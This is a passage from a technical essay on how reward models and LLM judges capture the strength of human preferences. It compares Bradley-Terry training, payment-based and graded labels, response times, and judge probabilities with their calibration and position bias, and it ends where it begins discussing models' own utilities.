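Knowing the order of the possible results isn't enough to choose the best action when an action has uncertain results. Suppose an AI system can take a safe action with a mediocre result, or a risky one with an 80 per cent chance of a good result and a 20 per cent chance of a bad one. If the good result is 1 unit better than the mediocre one and the bad result is 3 units worse, the risky action is better by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. If the bad result is 5 units worse, the risky action is worse by 0.2 on average. The order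 of the three results is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that comparisons without errors, which reveal only order, aren't enough to find the best behaviour when chance affects the outcome.

### Training that uses the size of the gaps

The standard way to train a language model on a reward model's scores also depends on their size. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which is the average score minus the same kind of penalty that DPO uses. For two responses, let g be the learned gap, p₀ the probability of the better response before training, and p the probability afterwards. Training maximises

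p × g − τ × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved, and τ is again the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference, so

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + g/τ.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(g/τ), as DPO does. With τ = 1, the odds of the right dose rise by a factor of 2.7 and the odds of the correct spelling by a factor of 7.4. If both odds were even before training, the trained model gives the right dose 73 per cent of the time and the correct spelling 88 per cent of the time, as often as the labellers picked them.

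We can compare this with training on the true gaps, using a slightly stronger penalty (τ = 1.59) so that the model moves equally far in total:

| | Before training | Learned gaps | True gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Gives the correct spelling | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| Average loss, both prompts together | 2.25 | 1.14 | 0.51 |

Training on the learned reward gaps improves the model, but too much of the change that the penalty permits goes to correcting spelling. A weaker penalty would make both misspellings and wrong doses rarer, but wrong doses would still be more common.

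Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several responses to a prompt, subtract their average score from each score, and usually divide by the standard deviation. With one good and one bad response to each prompt, this turns both learned gaps into 2. This removes the difference in noise between the prompts, but it also removes any difference in importance, because a typical improvement now counts equally on every prompt.

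The result also depends on which responses the model happens to produce. If four of eight responses have the right dose, the gap between right and wrong responses is 2 after division by the standard deviation. If seven do, the standard deviation is smaller and the gap is 3.0. When all eight responses are nearly equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation can turn slight differences into large ones.

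A similar problem arises when engineers train one reward model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of safety, then add the two scores. Suppose response A is more helpful than response B by 1 unit but less safe by 2, so B is better overall. If the noise scale is 0.5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, the learned gaps are 2 in A's favour and 1 in B's, so the sum favours A. Giving safety four times the weight would correct this, but the engineers would have to know the ratio of the two noise scales. If that ratio varies between topics, no single weight is right for all of them.

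### Why the scores may still contain some strength

Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that uses additional signs of preference strength, but in an appendix they argue that ordinary comparison training usually picks up some information about strength too.

The training loss is lowest when the network correctly predicts how often people choose one kind of response over another. If they choose it 90 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.33 when the network predicts 90 per cent, 0.47 when it predicts 99, and 0.55 when it predicts 60. In the Bradley-Terry model, this frequency determines the gap between the two rewards.

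The network also has to fit all its comparisons with one set of scores, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Networks tend to give similar scores to similar responses, which lets them combine labels from many pairs that people compared only once. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if the learned gaps were arbitrary, reward models would probably not have worked as well as they have. This is weaker evidence, since a model that ranks responses correctly but gets the gaps only roughly right might work well too.

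They tested the argument on simulated people whose utilities they knew. For random pairs of options, they measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps, which is 0 if the network has learned nothing about size and 1 if the gaps are proportional. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored well above 0 in every condition, including one where the simulated people made no errors. Choice frequencies couldn't have supplied information about size in that condition, so it must have come from how the network generalises.

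In the simulation, groups of labellers differed only in how fast they responded, and the noise in their choices was the same for every group. The result therefore shows that a network can recover gaps from single labels when the noise is constant. That assumption fails in the example of the dose and the spelling.

How much this matters depends on how widely the noise varies. Suppose the true gaps and the noise scales both follow lognormal curves across prompts, and the network learns each ratio of gap to noise perfectly. If we pick two prompts at random, the chance that the larger learned gap belongs to the larger true gap is:

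| Spread of the noise scales, compared with the spread of the true gaps (both on a log scale) | Noise unrelated to importance | Noise tends to be higher where more is at stake (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 85% | 83% |
| Equally wide | 75% | 67% |
| Twice as wide | 65% | 50% |

Gaps between learned rewards are therefore useful evidence of strength of preference unless the noise varies a lot. They are least reliable when the most important questions are also the hardest to judge, as may be true in medicine or law. In the worst case in the table, they do no better than chance.

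### Do score gaps match what labellers choose?

So far we have assumed that the network correctly learns how often labellers choose each response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), using two data sets in which several people had judged each pair. Labellers disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt, and relatively few came from errors.

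If score gaps followed choice frequencies, they would be large where labellers agreed and small where they were split. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each reward model favoured the response to which it gave the higher score. The table shows the average probability that the model's scores implied for that response:

| Reward model | Labellers agreed on the better response | Most labellers called it a tie |
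|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a leading model at the time (MultiPref) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority votes (MultiPref) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every vote (MultiPref) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority votes (HelpSteer2) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every vote (HelpSteer2) | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The gaps were smaller for ties, as they should be, but not by much. The figures for ties overstate the problem somewhat, because they always refer to the response that the model scored higher and so can't fall below 0.5. If a model's gaps on tied pairs were pure error with a standard deviation of 1, the average figure would still be 0.67.

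The disputed pairs are harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' rewards for the two responses differed about as much in these pairs as in pairs where labellers agreed. One of their models, trained on ratings from 1 to 5 instead of comparisons, had an average reward gap of 1.57 when labellers agreed, 0.86 for ties, and 1.34 when some labellers strongly preferred one response and some the other.

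Majority voting may be part of the reason, because a vote of three to two and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Suppose each labeller independently picks response A with probability 0.7. The learned gap would be 0.85 with one labeller per pair, 1.3 with majority votes of three, and 1.6 with majority votes of five, although nobody's preference is any stronger. But training on every vote didn't solve the problem. To predict a small gap for a disputed pair, the network has to detect from the text that people will disagree about it.

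Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) looked at calibration more directly in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. If a reward model is calibrated, the first response wins in 80 per cent of the pairs where the model gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning. They found that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with how often a model prefers the correct response in a standard benchmark. More accurate models therefore tend to give more trustworthy probabilities, but accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration.

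A model can also be calibrated overall while making errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain on two kinds of days, when it rains on 20 per cent of one kind and 40 per cent of the other. A reward model might similarly predict 80 per cent for two topics where the true figures are 70 and 90. Its reward gap would be 1.4 for both topics, but the true log-odds are 0.85 for one and 2.2 for the other.

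Even a reward model with no such errors can rank improvements wrongly. The model that gave the misspelt word twice the gap of the wrong dose was perfectly calibrated, since it predicted that labellers would choose the answer without the mistake 88 per cent of the time for the misspelling and 73 per cent for the dose, and they did. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Thies and colleagues tested whether larger gaps go with differences that people consider more important. Researchers could test this by showing people both pairs and asking which of the two mistakes they would rather correct.

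## Can richer labels supply the missing strength?

Engineers who want a reward model to treat a wrong dose as worse than a misspelt word can ask labellers for more than a choice between two responses. They can ask how much an improvement is worth, how much better the chosen response is, or which of two improvements matters more. They can also record how long each choice takes. Each of these adds information about strength of preference but has its own distortions.

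### What wins alone can't settle

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training method can always find the best model from labels that record only which response won. Their proof needs just two prompts. Suppose a company can release either of these language models:

| | Medical question | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Right dose | Misspelt word |
| Model 2 | Wrong dose | Correct spelling |

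1. One developer cares more about the dose, so Model 1 is better by her standards. Another cares more about spelling, so Model 2 is better by his.
2. Both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the correct spelling to the misspelling, so they label the responses identically.
3. A training method that receives identical labels picks the same model for both developers.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

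More labels don't help, because the developers would agree on all of them. Whitfill and Slocum also show that the missing information is a common unit across prompts. Which model is best doesn't depend on where each prompt's zero is set, but it can change if the prompts have different units.

The theorem treats labels as noiseless, meaning that a labeller always picks the response she prefers. Bradley-Terry assumes that she sometimes picks the other one, and uses how often she does so to estimate how strong her preference is. If the first developer's choices were more consistent for doses and the second's for spelling, their labels would differ and a training method could tell the two developers apart. The theorem therefore shows that win-or-loss labels can reveal strength of preference only through their noise, which is consistent with Bradley-Terry.

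Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the noise in people's choices contains information about strength of preference. People would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice nearly every time, but they would also choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake nearly every time. Most data sets also compare each pair only once. Their third argument, which is weaker, counts it against Bradley-Terry that the strengths their labellers reported don't follow a logistic curve. But the model requires the noise within each pair to be logistic, and doesn't restrict how the gaps in strength vary from pair to pair.

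### Putting a price on an improvement

Their alternative is to ask a labeller for the most she would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), then trains the language model so that the preferred response's lead is proportional to that amount. IPO, by contrast, sets the same target lead for every pair that people compared only once.

Payments can preserve a difference in importance that choice frequencies hide. Suppose the right dose is worth $4 to a labeller, but she is only 73 per cent sure which dose is right. She should pay up to 4 × (0.73 − 0.27) = $1.84 for the response she thinks is correct. If correct spelling is worth 50 cents to her and she is 88 per cent sure of it, she should pay up to 38 cents. Her uncertainty reduces the ratio of the two amounts from 8 to 4.8, but she would still pay more for the dose. This only works if she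 realises how much depends on the dose.

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such judgments from five labellers, who reported that stating an amount made each comparison take 6 to 10 per cent longer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was an error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

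The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. DPO in effect picks the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO adds up the payments. CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 32 of these and DPO in 4, and the labeller considered the models equally good in the other 12.

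This is good evidence that the payments contain information about trade-offs that wins lack. But the same group of labellers supplied both the payments and the verdicts, so some of the agreement may come from people adding up their own numbers.

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the rewards implied by each method with payments not used in training, and found that CDPO's squared error was 56 per cent lower. This comparison favours CDPO, which they trained to minimise that error. A model whose gaps were all twice the payments would have every ratio right, but its squared error would be as large as that of a model that predicted zero for every pair. They reduced this problem by giving the payments the same overall spread as Bradley-Terry gaps, but a correlation would have been a fairer test.

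They then used both methods to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, judged whether each preferred response was better in substance or in style:

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
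| The same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where labellers would have paid more and much worse on style, as expected of a method that gives up small improvements for large ones. However, both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for the win rates. Both models also favoured the preferred response only about as often as expected by chance. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, this rate fell to 34 per cent for both. With a weaker penalty, it was 50 per cent for DPO and 65 per cent for CDPO. CDPO kept its advantage on the payment-weighted measure at all three penalty settings, but the size of that advantage varied from 4 to 28 percentage points.

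### Whose dollar?

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Exaggeration would be harmless if labellers inflated every amount by the same proportion, but they may inflate more for a medical answer, where a low figure seems callous.

Payments also reflect wealth, because a richer labeller can offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this step by noting that multiplying all the rewards by one number changes nothing. But with several labellers, the step divides by a different number for each, which can change which model comes out best.

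Suppose one labeller sees only medical answers and states payments of $2, $4 and $6, while another sees only letters and states 20, 40 and 60 cents. After the division, their labels are identical and no longer reflect the greater importance of the medical answers. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely avoid this, but the division would still give equal weight to someone who cares a great deal about the quality of answers and someone who hardly cares.

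Labellers also disagreed with each other. In a small check where several judged the same pairs, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

### Grading each preference

A simpler option is to ask how much better the chosen response is. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, collected over a million comparisons in which labellers called their choice significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or were unsure). As *Llama 2* (2023) reports, they then subtracted a margin m from the winner's lead in the Bradley-Terry loss:

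ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m))).

With a margin of 3, a lead of 3 has the same loss as a lead of zero in ordinary training, so training pushes the scores further apart. If people choose one kind of response 90 per cent of the time and every label has the same grade, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 2.2 without a margin, 3.1 with a margin of 1, and 5.1 with a margin of 3. The gap therefore depends on both the choice frequency and the number that the engineers assigned to the grade.

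The grades do contain information, since stronger stated preferences were more predictable. On helpfulness, the finished reward model agreed with the labeller's choice 81 per cent of the time when the labeller had called it significantly better, 68 per cent for better, 61 per cent for slightly better, and 55 per cent for the lowest grade.

It is less clear that margins are the best way to use this information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares margins with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as repeating the stronger labels. Suppose 90 people find a polite response slightly better than a curt one, and 10 find the curt one much better. With the ordinary loss, the odds are 90 to 10 and the learned gap is 2.2. With the scaled loss, the odds become 90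 to 30 and the learned gap falls to 1.1. If all 100 labels had the same grade, the scaling wouldn't change the best-fitting gap.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, ordinary training and training with margins both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. But when Wang and colleagues trained language models directly with the corresponding versions of DPO, all three won between 52.6 and 52.9 per cent of Arena-Hard comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3 points. RewardBench tests only the order of the scores, so the improvement on it doesn't show that the gaps between scores became more accurate.

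*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the most common practice is still to discard the grades and keep only the winner.

A grade can separate a strong preference from a weak one after a single comparison, which a plain label can't do. But one labeller's "better" may be another's "much better". Wang and colleagues found that agreement on the raw grades was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They raised this to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar grades for each pair, then removing pairs with widely differing grades and pairs whose grades averaged about zero. The final data therefore leave out many of the cases where strength was hardest to judge.

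Labellers may also grade each pair by the standards of its own task. They might grade a letter without mistakes "much better" than one with a misspelt word, and the right dose "much better" than the wrong one. Both pairs would get a margin of 3, and the grades would not provide a common unit across tasks.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Comparing the two improvements directly avoids that problem. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a labeller two pairs of responses, possibly to different prompts, and asking in which pair the preference is stronger. The weaker pair's gap, as the model currently estimates it, then serves as the margin for the stronger pair:

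loss = ln(1 + e^(−(gap in the stronger pair − gap in the weaker pair))).

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because training was unstable without these steps.

One such label is enough to choose between the two models in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. If correcting the dose matters more than correcting the spelling, Model 1 is better. This label is also ordinal, but the theorem covers only labels that compare responses to the same prompt. With three prompts, one comparison may not be enough, because correcting the dose may matter more than correcting either of two spelling mistakes but less than correcting both. As in Debreu's theorem, a rich enough set of comparisons would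 determine the ratios.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 3 billion parameters. UltraRM, a larger reward model, judged its responses against those of a model trained with ordinary DPO:

| Source of the strength labels | Trained on comparisons of preferences | Trained with margins from numerical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the UltraFeedback data set | 62.4% wins | 61.3% wins |
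| GPT-4.1-mini (smaller data set) | 62.2% wins | 56.9% wins |

No people took part in either test. Language models produced the UltraFeedback scores, and UltraRM was trained on the same data set. The results show that the training method works when such labels are available, but not that people can supply them reliably.

One of the robustness tests also casts doubt on the source of the improvement. Chittepu and colleagues flipped some labels at random, with a higher chance for pairs of similar strength. At the highest noise setting, a label comparing two preferences whose score gaps differed by 2 would be right only 53 per cent of the time. The trained model still won 59 per cent of its comparisons, against 56 per cent at the lowest noise setting. Chittepu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that much of the gain doesn't depend on getting the strengths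 right. When they gave every label the same chance of being flipped, more noise did reduce the win rate, so the labels seem to matter somewhat.

With this question, human labellers don't have to agree on what "much better" means or put a price on anything. But they have to read four responses instead of two and weigh very different kinds of improvement against each other. A labeller who can't check the dose still can't tell which pair matters more. Her answers will also vary, and using their frequency to measure how much stronger one preference is than another would raise the original problem again.

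### Speed and agreement as labels

Response times take almost no effort to record. In the drift-diffusion model, a person's tendency to choose one option, divided by her average decision time, is proportional to the difference in utility between the options. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a training loss on this model, designed so that small errors in estimating the times don't bias the rewards. On data about people's preferences between images, training with this loss did significantly better than training on choices alone.

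*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples of her choices. The paper proves that win-or-loss labels alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times can make it possible. The proof assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing, although some people are more cautious than others.

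Kaufmann and colleagues need a weaker assumption. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeller. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. Training then maximises the probability of this ranking, treating it as a series of choices in which each comparison has a weight of e^gap.

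Suppose a labeller makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the model gives the first pair a gap of 1.7 and the second a gap of 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is

e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42.

If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.17, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

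In simulations where faster choices really did come from larger gaps, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match Bradley-Terry. The results were different on MultiPref, in which four people had judged each pair of real responses. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of strength and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

| Signal | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
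|---|---|
| Response time | Poor: not a useful signal in these data |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 0.6 points higher, which could easily be chance |
| Agreement between labellers | 3.0 points higher |

They suggest that the response times failed because labellers also had to grade and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to strength. Even without those tasks, response times would still depend on how long the text takes to read. A labeller may need two minutes to read a long medical answer and five seconds to spot a misspelt word in a letter. ResponseRank can group responses by length, but then it no longer compares the medical answer with the letter.

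The most successful signal, agreement, is a choice frequency across people. It distinguishes a unanimous vote from a narrow one, which a single label can't do. But 88 per cent of labellers noticed the misspelling and only 73 per cent picked the right dose, so a ranking by agreement would put the spelling above the dose. Agreement may therefore have helped mainly by identifying the more trustworthy labels, which improves the order of the scores without necessarily making the gaps between them more accurate.

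### Borrowing strength from another reward model

Some methods avoid collecting new labels by taking the margin from a reward model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the reward model's confidence to set margins, which is cheaper than collecting human grades, and reports better accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues list several other versions, including one that averages the gaps across a group of reward models.

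This is a circular way to learn strength if the reward model was trained on plain comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum make this objection to two such methods. The first reward model gave the wrong dose a gap of 1 and the misspelt word a gap of 2. If engineers use those gaps as margins and train a second model on the same labels, the best-fitting gaps become 1.6 and 3.9. The spelling mistake then counts 2.3 times as much as the wrong dose, up from twice as much.

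The second model may still rank responses better, because margins can change how it generalises and averaging several models can reduce the influence of wrong labels. Chittepu and colleagues also take the size of each margin from the model itself, but an outside label decides which of the two gaps should be larger. A reward model trained on doctors' choices could likewise supply useful margins for medical prompts, because doctors notice wrong doses that the original labellers missed.

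## Are a language model judge's probabilities degrees of preference?

Engineers can also replace human labellers with a language model, called a judge, that assesses which of two responses is better. A judge can give a probability for every pair, such as a 0.8 probability that response A is better, so it seems to supply the graded information that a single human label lacks. Whether it does so depends on how the engineers obtain the number and what the number means.

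### How an answer becomes a probability

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a graded score from a judge:

- *Token probabilities*: A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.57 and "B" 0.03, with the rest going to words such as "Both". Ignoring the rest gives A a probability of 0.57/0.60 = 0.95.
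- *Repeated sampling*: The engineers ask the same question many times and count how often the judge answers "A".
- *Stated confidence*: The judge writes down a number.

If the judge answers immediately, repeated sampling at the standard temperature should give the same result as the token probabilities, apart from sampling error. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The model computes a score for each token, and with only two possible answers the probability of "A" follows the logit formula, with the difference between the two scores as the gap and the temperature as the noise scale. A probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 means that the scores differ by 2.94. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds to 1.47, and the probability falls to 0.81. An analyst who took the log-odds as a utility gap would conclude that the gap had halved, even though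 the scores had not changed.

Repeated sampling and token probabilities give more divergent results when the judge reasons step by step before answering. Suppose its reasoning favours A in seven runs out of ten, and it then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it argued for. Repeated sampling puts the probability of A at about 0.7. The token probabilities from a single run put it at 0.99 or 0.01, because they measure how likely the judge is to choose A given that run's reasoning.

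Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured a judge's uncertainty by the standard deviation of its answer, which is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.5 when it is evenly split. When GPT-4o chose between pairs of responses from RewardBench, the standard deviation averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A judge that gave one response in every pair a probability of 0.8 would average 0.4, so GPT-4o was close to certain even without reasoning.

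Reasoning can still improve a judge's verdicts. It raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 68.6 to 74.2 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5 to 88.6 per cent. Engineers who want both reasoning and a meaningful probability can average over several runs, though this takes more computation.

### What 0.8 could mean

Even when all three methods give 0.8, we can read the number in three ways:

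- *A forecast*: 80 per cent of people would choose A. To test this, researchers need many people's votes on each pair.
- *Confidence*: there is an 80 per cent chance that A is better. To test whether this confidence is calibrated, they need pairs with a known right answer.
- *Degree*: A is better by a certain amount, such as a utility gap of 1.4. To test this, they need a separate measure of how much better A is.

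The wrong dose and the misspelt word show how far apart these can be. Suppose a judge can check both the medicine and the spelling:

| | Right dose over wrong dose | Correct spelling over misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who would choose it | 73% | 88% |
| The judge's confidence that it is better | 99% | 99% |
| How much better it is | 4 | 0.5 |

A judge that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the better response in both pairs would be well calibrated about which response is better, but it would predict the labellers' choices poorly, and its probabilities would not show that the dose matters more.

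The reading that engineers need depends on their purpose. Liu and colleagues describe training on a judge's labels as replacing the human choice probability with an artificial one, which requires the judge to forecast people's choices. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to do this by matching the whole spread of people's ratings instead of a single verdict. A judge trained this way should give 0.73 for the dose, even if it could identify the right one.

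### Forecasts and confidence put to the test

There is some evidence that judges' probabilities help predict people's choices. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9 and compared the results with people's votes in MT-Bench, a set of conversations that several people had judged. The mean squared error fell from 0.145 when they used only the most likely score for each response to 0.097 when they used the average and spread of the possible scores.

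Some of that improvement may come from hedging alone. If a judge picks the winner 80 per cent of the time, predicting 0.8 for every pick gives an error of 0.16, while predicting 1 gives 0.20. The hedged predictions have a lower error even though they don't distinguish doubtful picks from clear ones.

Analysts can also convert a judge's scores into forecasts of human choices by fitting them to human votes. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the gap between two scores by a number β and applies the logistic function to the result. The method fits β separately for each judge and each collection of votes, and the resulting probabilities are approximately calibrated for most combinations. A score gap of 2 would mean a 73 per cent chance that the judge agrees with the human choice if β is 0.5, and an 88 per cent chance if β is 1. A score gap therefore doesn't correspond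 to a fixed probability until someone compares the judge's scores with people's choices.

Without such a correction, the probabilities can be badly wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) groups 490 pairs by the probability that a judge gave A, then compares the average in each group with how often A won:

| Range of probabilities | Stated probability, average | A won | Token probability, average | A won |
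|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The stated probabilities missed by 0.12 on average and the token probabilities by 0.27. In the top group, the token probabilities imply log-odds of 3.9, but the results imply only 0.45. Even the order is unreliable, since A won less often when its stated probability was around 0.69 than when it was around 0.43. (The averages give each group equal weight, however few pairs it contains.)

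Stated probabilities did better here, but they aren't generally trustworthy either. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are correct. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) covers judgments of how relevant texts are to a search query. Gemma's average confidence in that study was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong, a difference too small to be much help in finding the errors.

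### Which response comes first

A judge's probability can also depend on the order in which it sees the responses. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second. There are two obvious ways to combine the numbers:

| | Combined probability | Implied utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.76 | 1.16 |

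The first method gives how often the judge would pick A if the engineers randomized the order. The second is correct if the first position adds a constant amount to the log-odds. Here it adds 1.78, and removing it leaves a gap of 1.16, nearly twice the gap from the first method.

When the judge is overconfident, averaging log-odds can let one near-certain answer dominate the result. If the first probability were 0.999 instead of 0.95, the average probability would rise only to 0.67, but the average log-odds would correspond to a probability of 0.96.

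The effect of position varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 of them on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. A judge that ignored position would pick the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2. If there are no ties, Qwen's figure means that reversing the order changed its choice on at least 38 per cent of the pairs. Gemini's low figure does not prove that it ignored position, because a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on equally many others would also score close to zero.

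The direction of position bias also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on position for 908 samples from SummEval, a collection of summaries. It picked the second summary in both orders for 794 of these samples and the first for only one. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option in the choices that *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) analyses. Engineers therefore can't correct every judge by the same amount.

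When a judge's probabilities are averaged over both orders of the texts, a result of 0.5 may come from two confident answers that contradict each other. In the study of search results, between 24 and 45 per cent of verdicts changed with the order, and in about three-quarters of those cases the judge's confidence was above 0.95 both times. An analyst who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the judge had rated the texts equally relevant.

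*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) finds that four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60 to 69 per cent of the pairs where order did not change the verdict, and on 47 to 51 per cent of the pairs where it did. The second range is almost inevitably near 50 per cent, because a judge that changes its verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders. The first range shows that a consistent judge can still be wrong on about a third of pairs.

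A judge that changes its verdict when the options are swapped may still have a basis for choosing. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes judges that compared an original research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation in that order correctly identified the flaw 92 per cent of the time. Even when judges picked the original in both orders, several reported less confidence when it came second.

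A judge's probabilities can contain information that its verdicts lack. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge each pair of responses in both orders. Combining the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7 per cent on RewardBench, counting a tie as half right. Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner raised accuracy to 73.1 per cent. When the two verdicts conflicted, the more confident one was therefore right more often than not.

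### Judges' probabilities as training labels

Engineers have trained models on such probabilities since at least 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI*. They showed a judge model two responses and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one. They then used its probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" as soft labels, meaning training labels between 0 and 1. When the judge answered without reasoning first, soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. The researchers suspected that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

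When the judge used reasoning, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8, which helped slightly, and then to between 0.4 and 0.6, which helped more. The narrower limits allow a gap of at most 0.41. Since nearly all the original labels lay outside these limits, nearly all became exactly 0.4 or 0.6. As with label smoothing, the labels then showed which response the judge had picked but almost nothing about how strongly it preferred that response.

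Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to compare pairs of responses. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of presentation and trained a reward model on these soft labels. People preferred summaries from a model trained with this reward model to those from a baseline without such training 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human labels. In conversations designed to test harmlessness, people rated 88 per cent of responses harmless when the model was trained on PaLM 2's labels, compared with 76 per cent for human labels.

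These results show that a judge can replace human labellers on some tasks, but they don't show that its probabilities measure strength of preference. Lee and colleagues rounded each label to a plain win before comparing it with people's choices, so a label of 0.51 counted the same as one of 0.99.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) tests more directly whether the sizes of the probabilities help. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to judges' probabilities and, separately, to their verdicts alone, then compares the resulting rankings with people's. Discarding the sizes can give a better ranking when the judge is very inconsistent. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judging summaries, the average correlation was 0.33 with the probabilities and 0.36 with the verdicts. The probabilities worked better for more consistent judges.

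### Utilities from a model's own choices

The judges so far assess other models' responses. Researchers have also asked language models what they themselves would prefer, and treated the answers like a person's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty:

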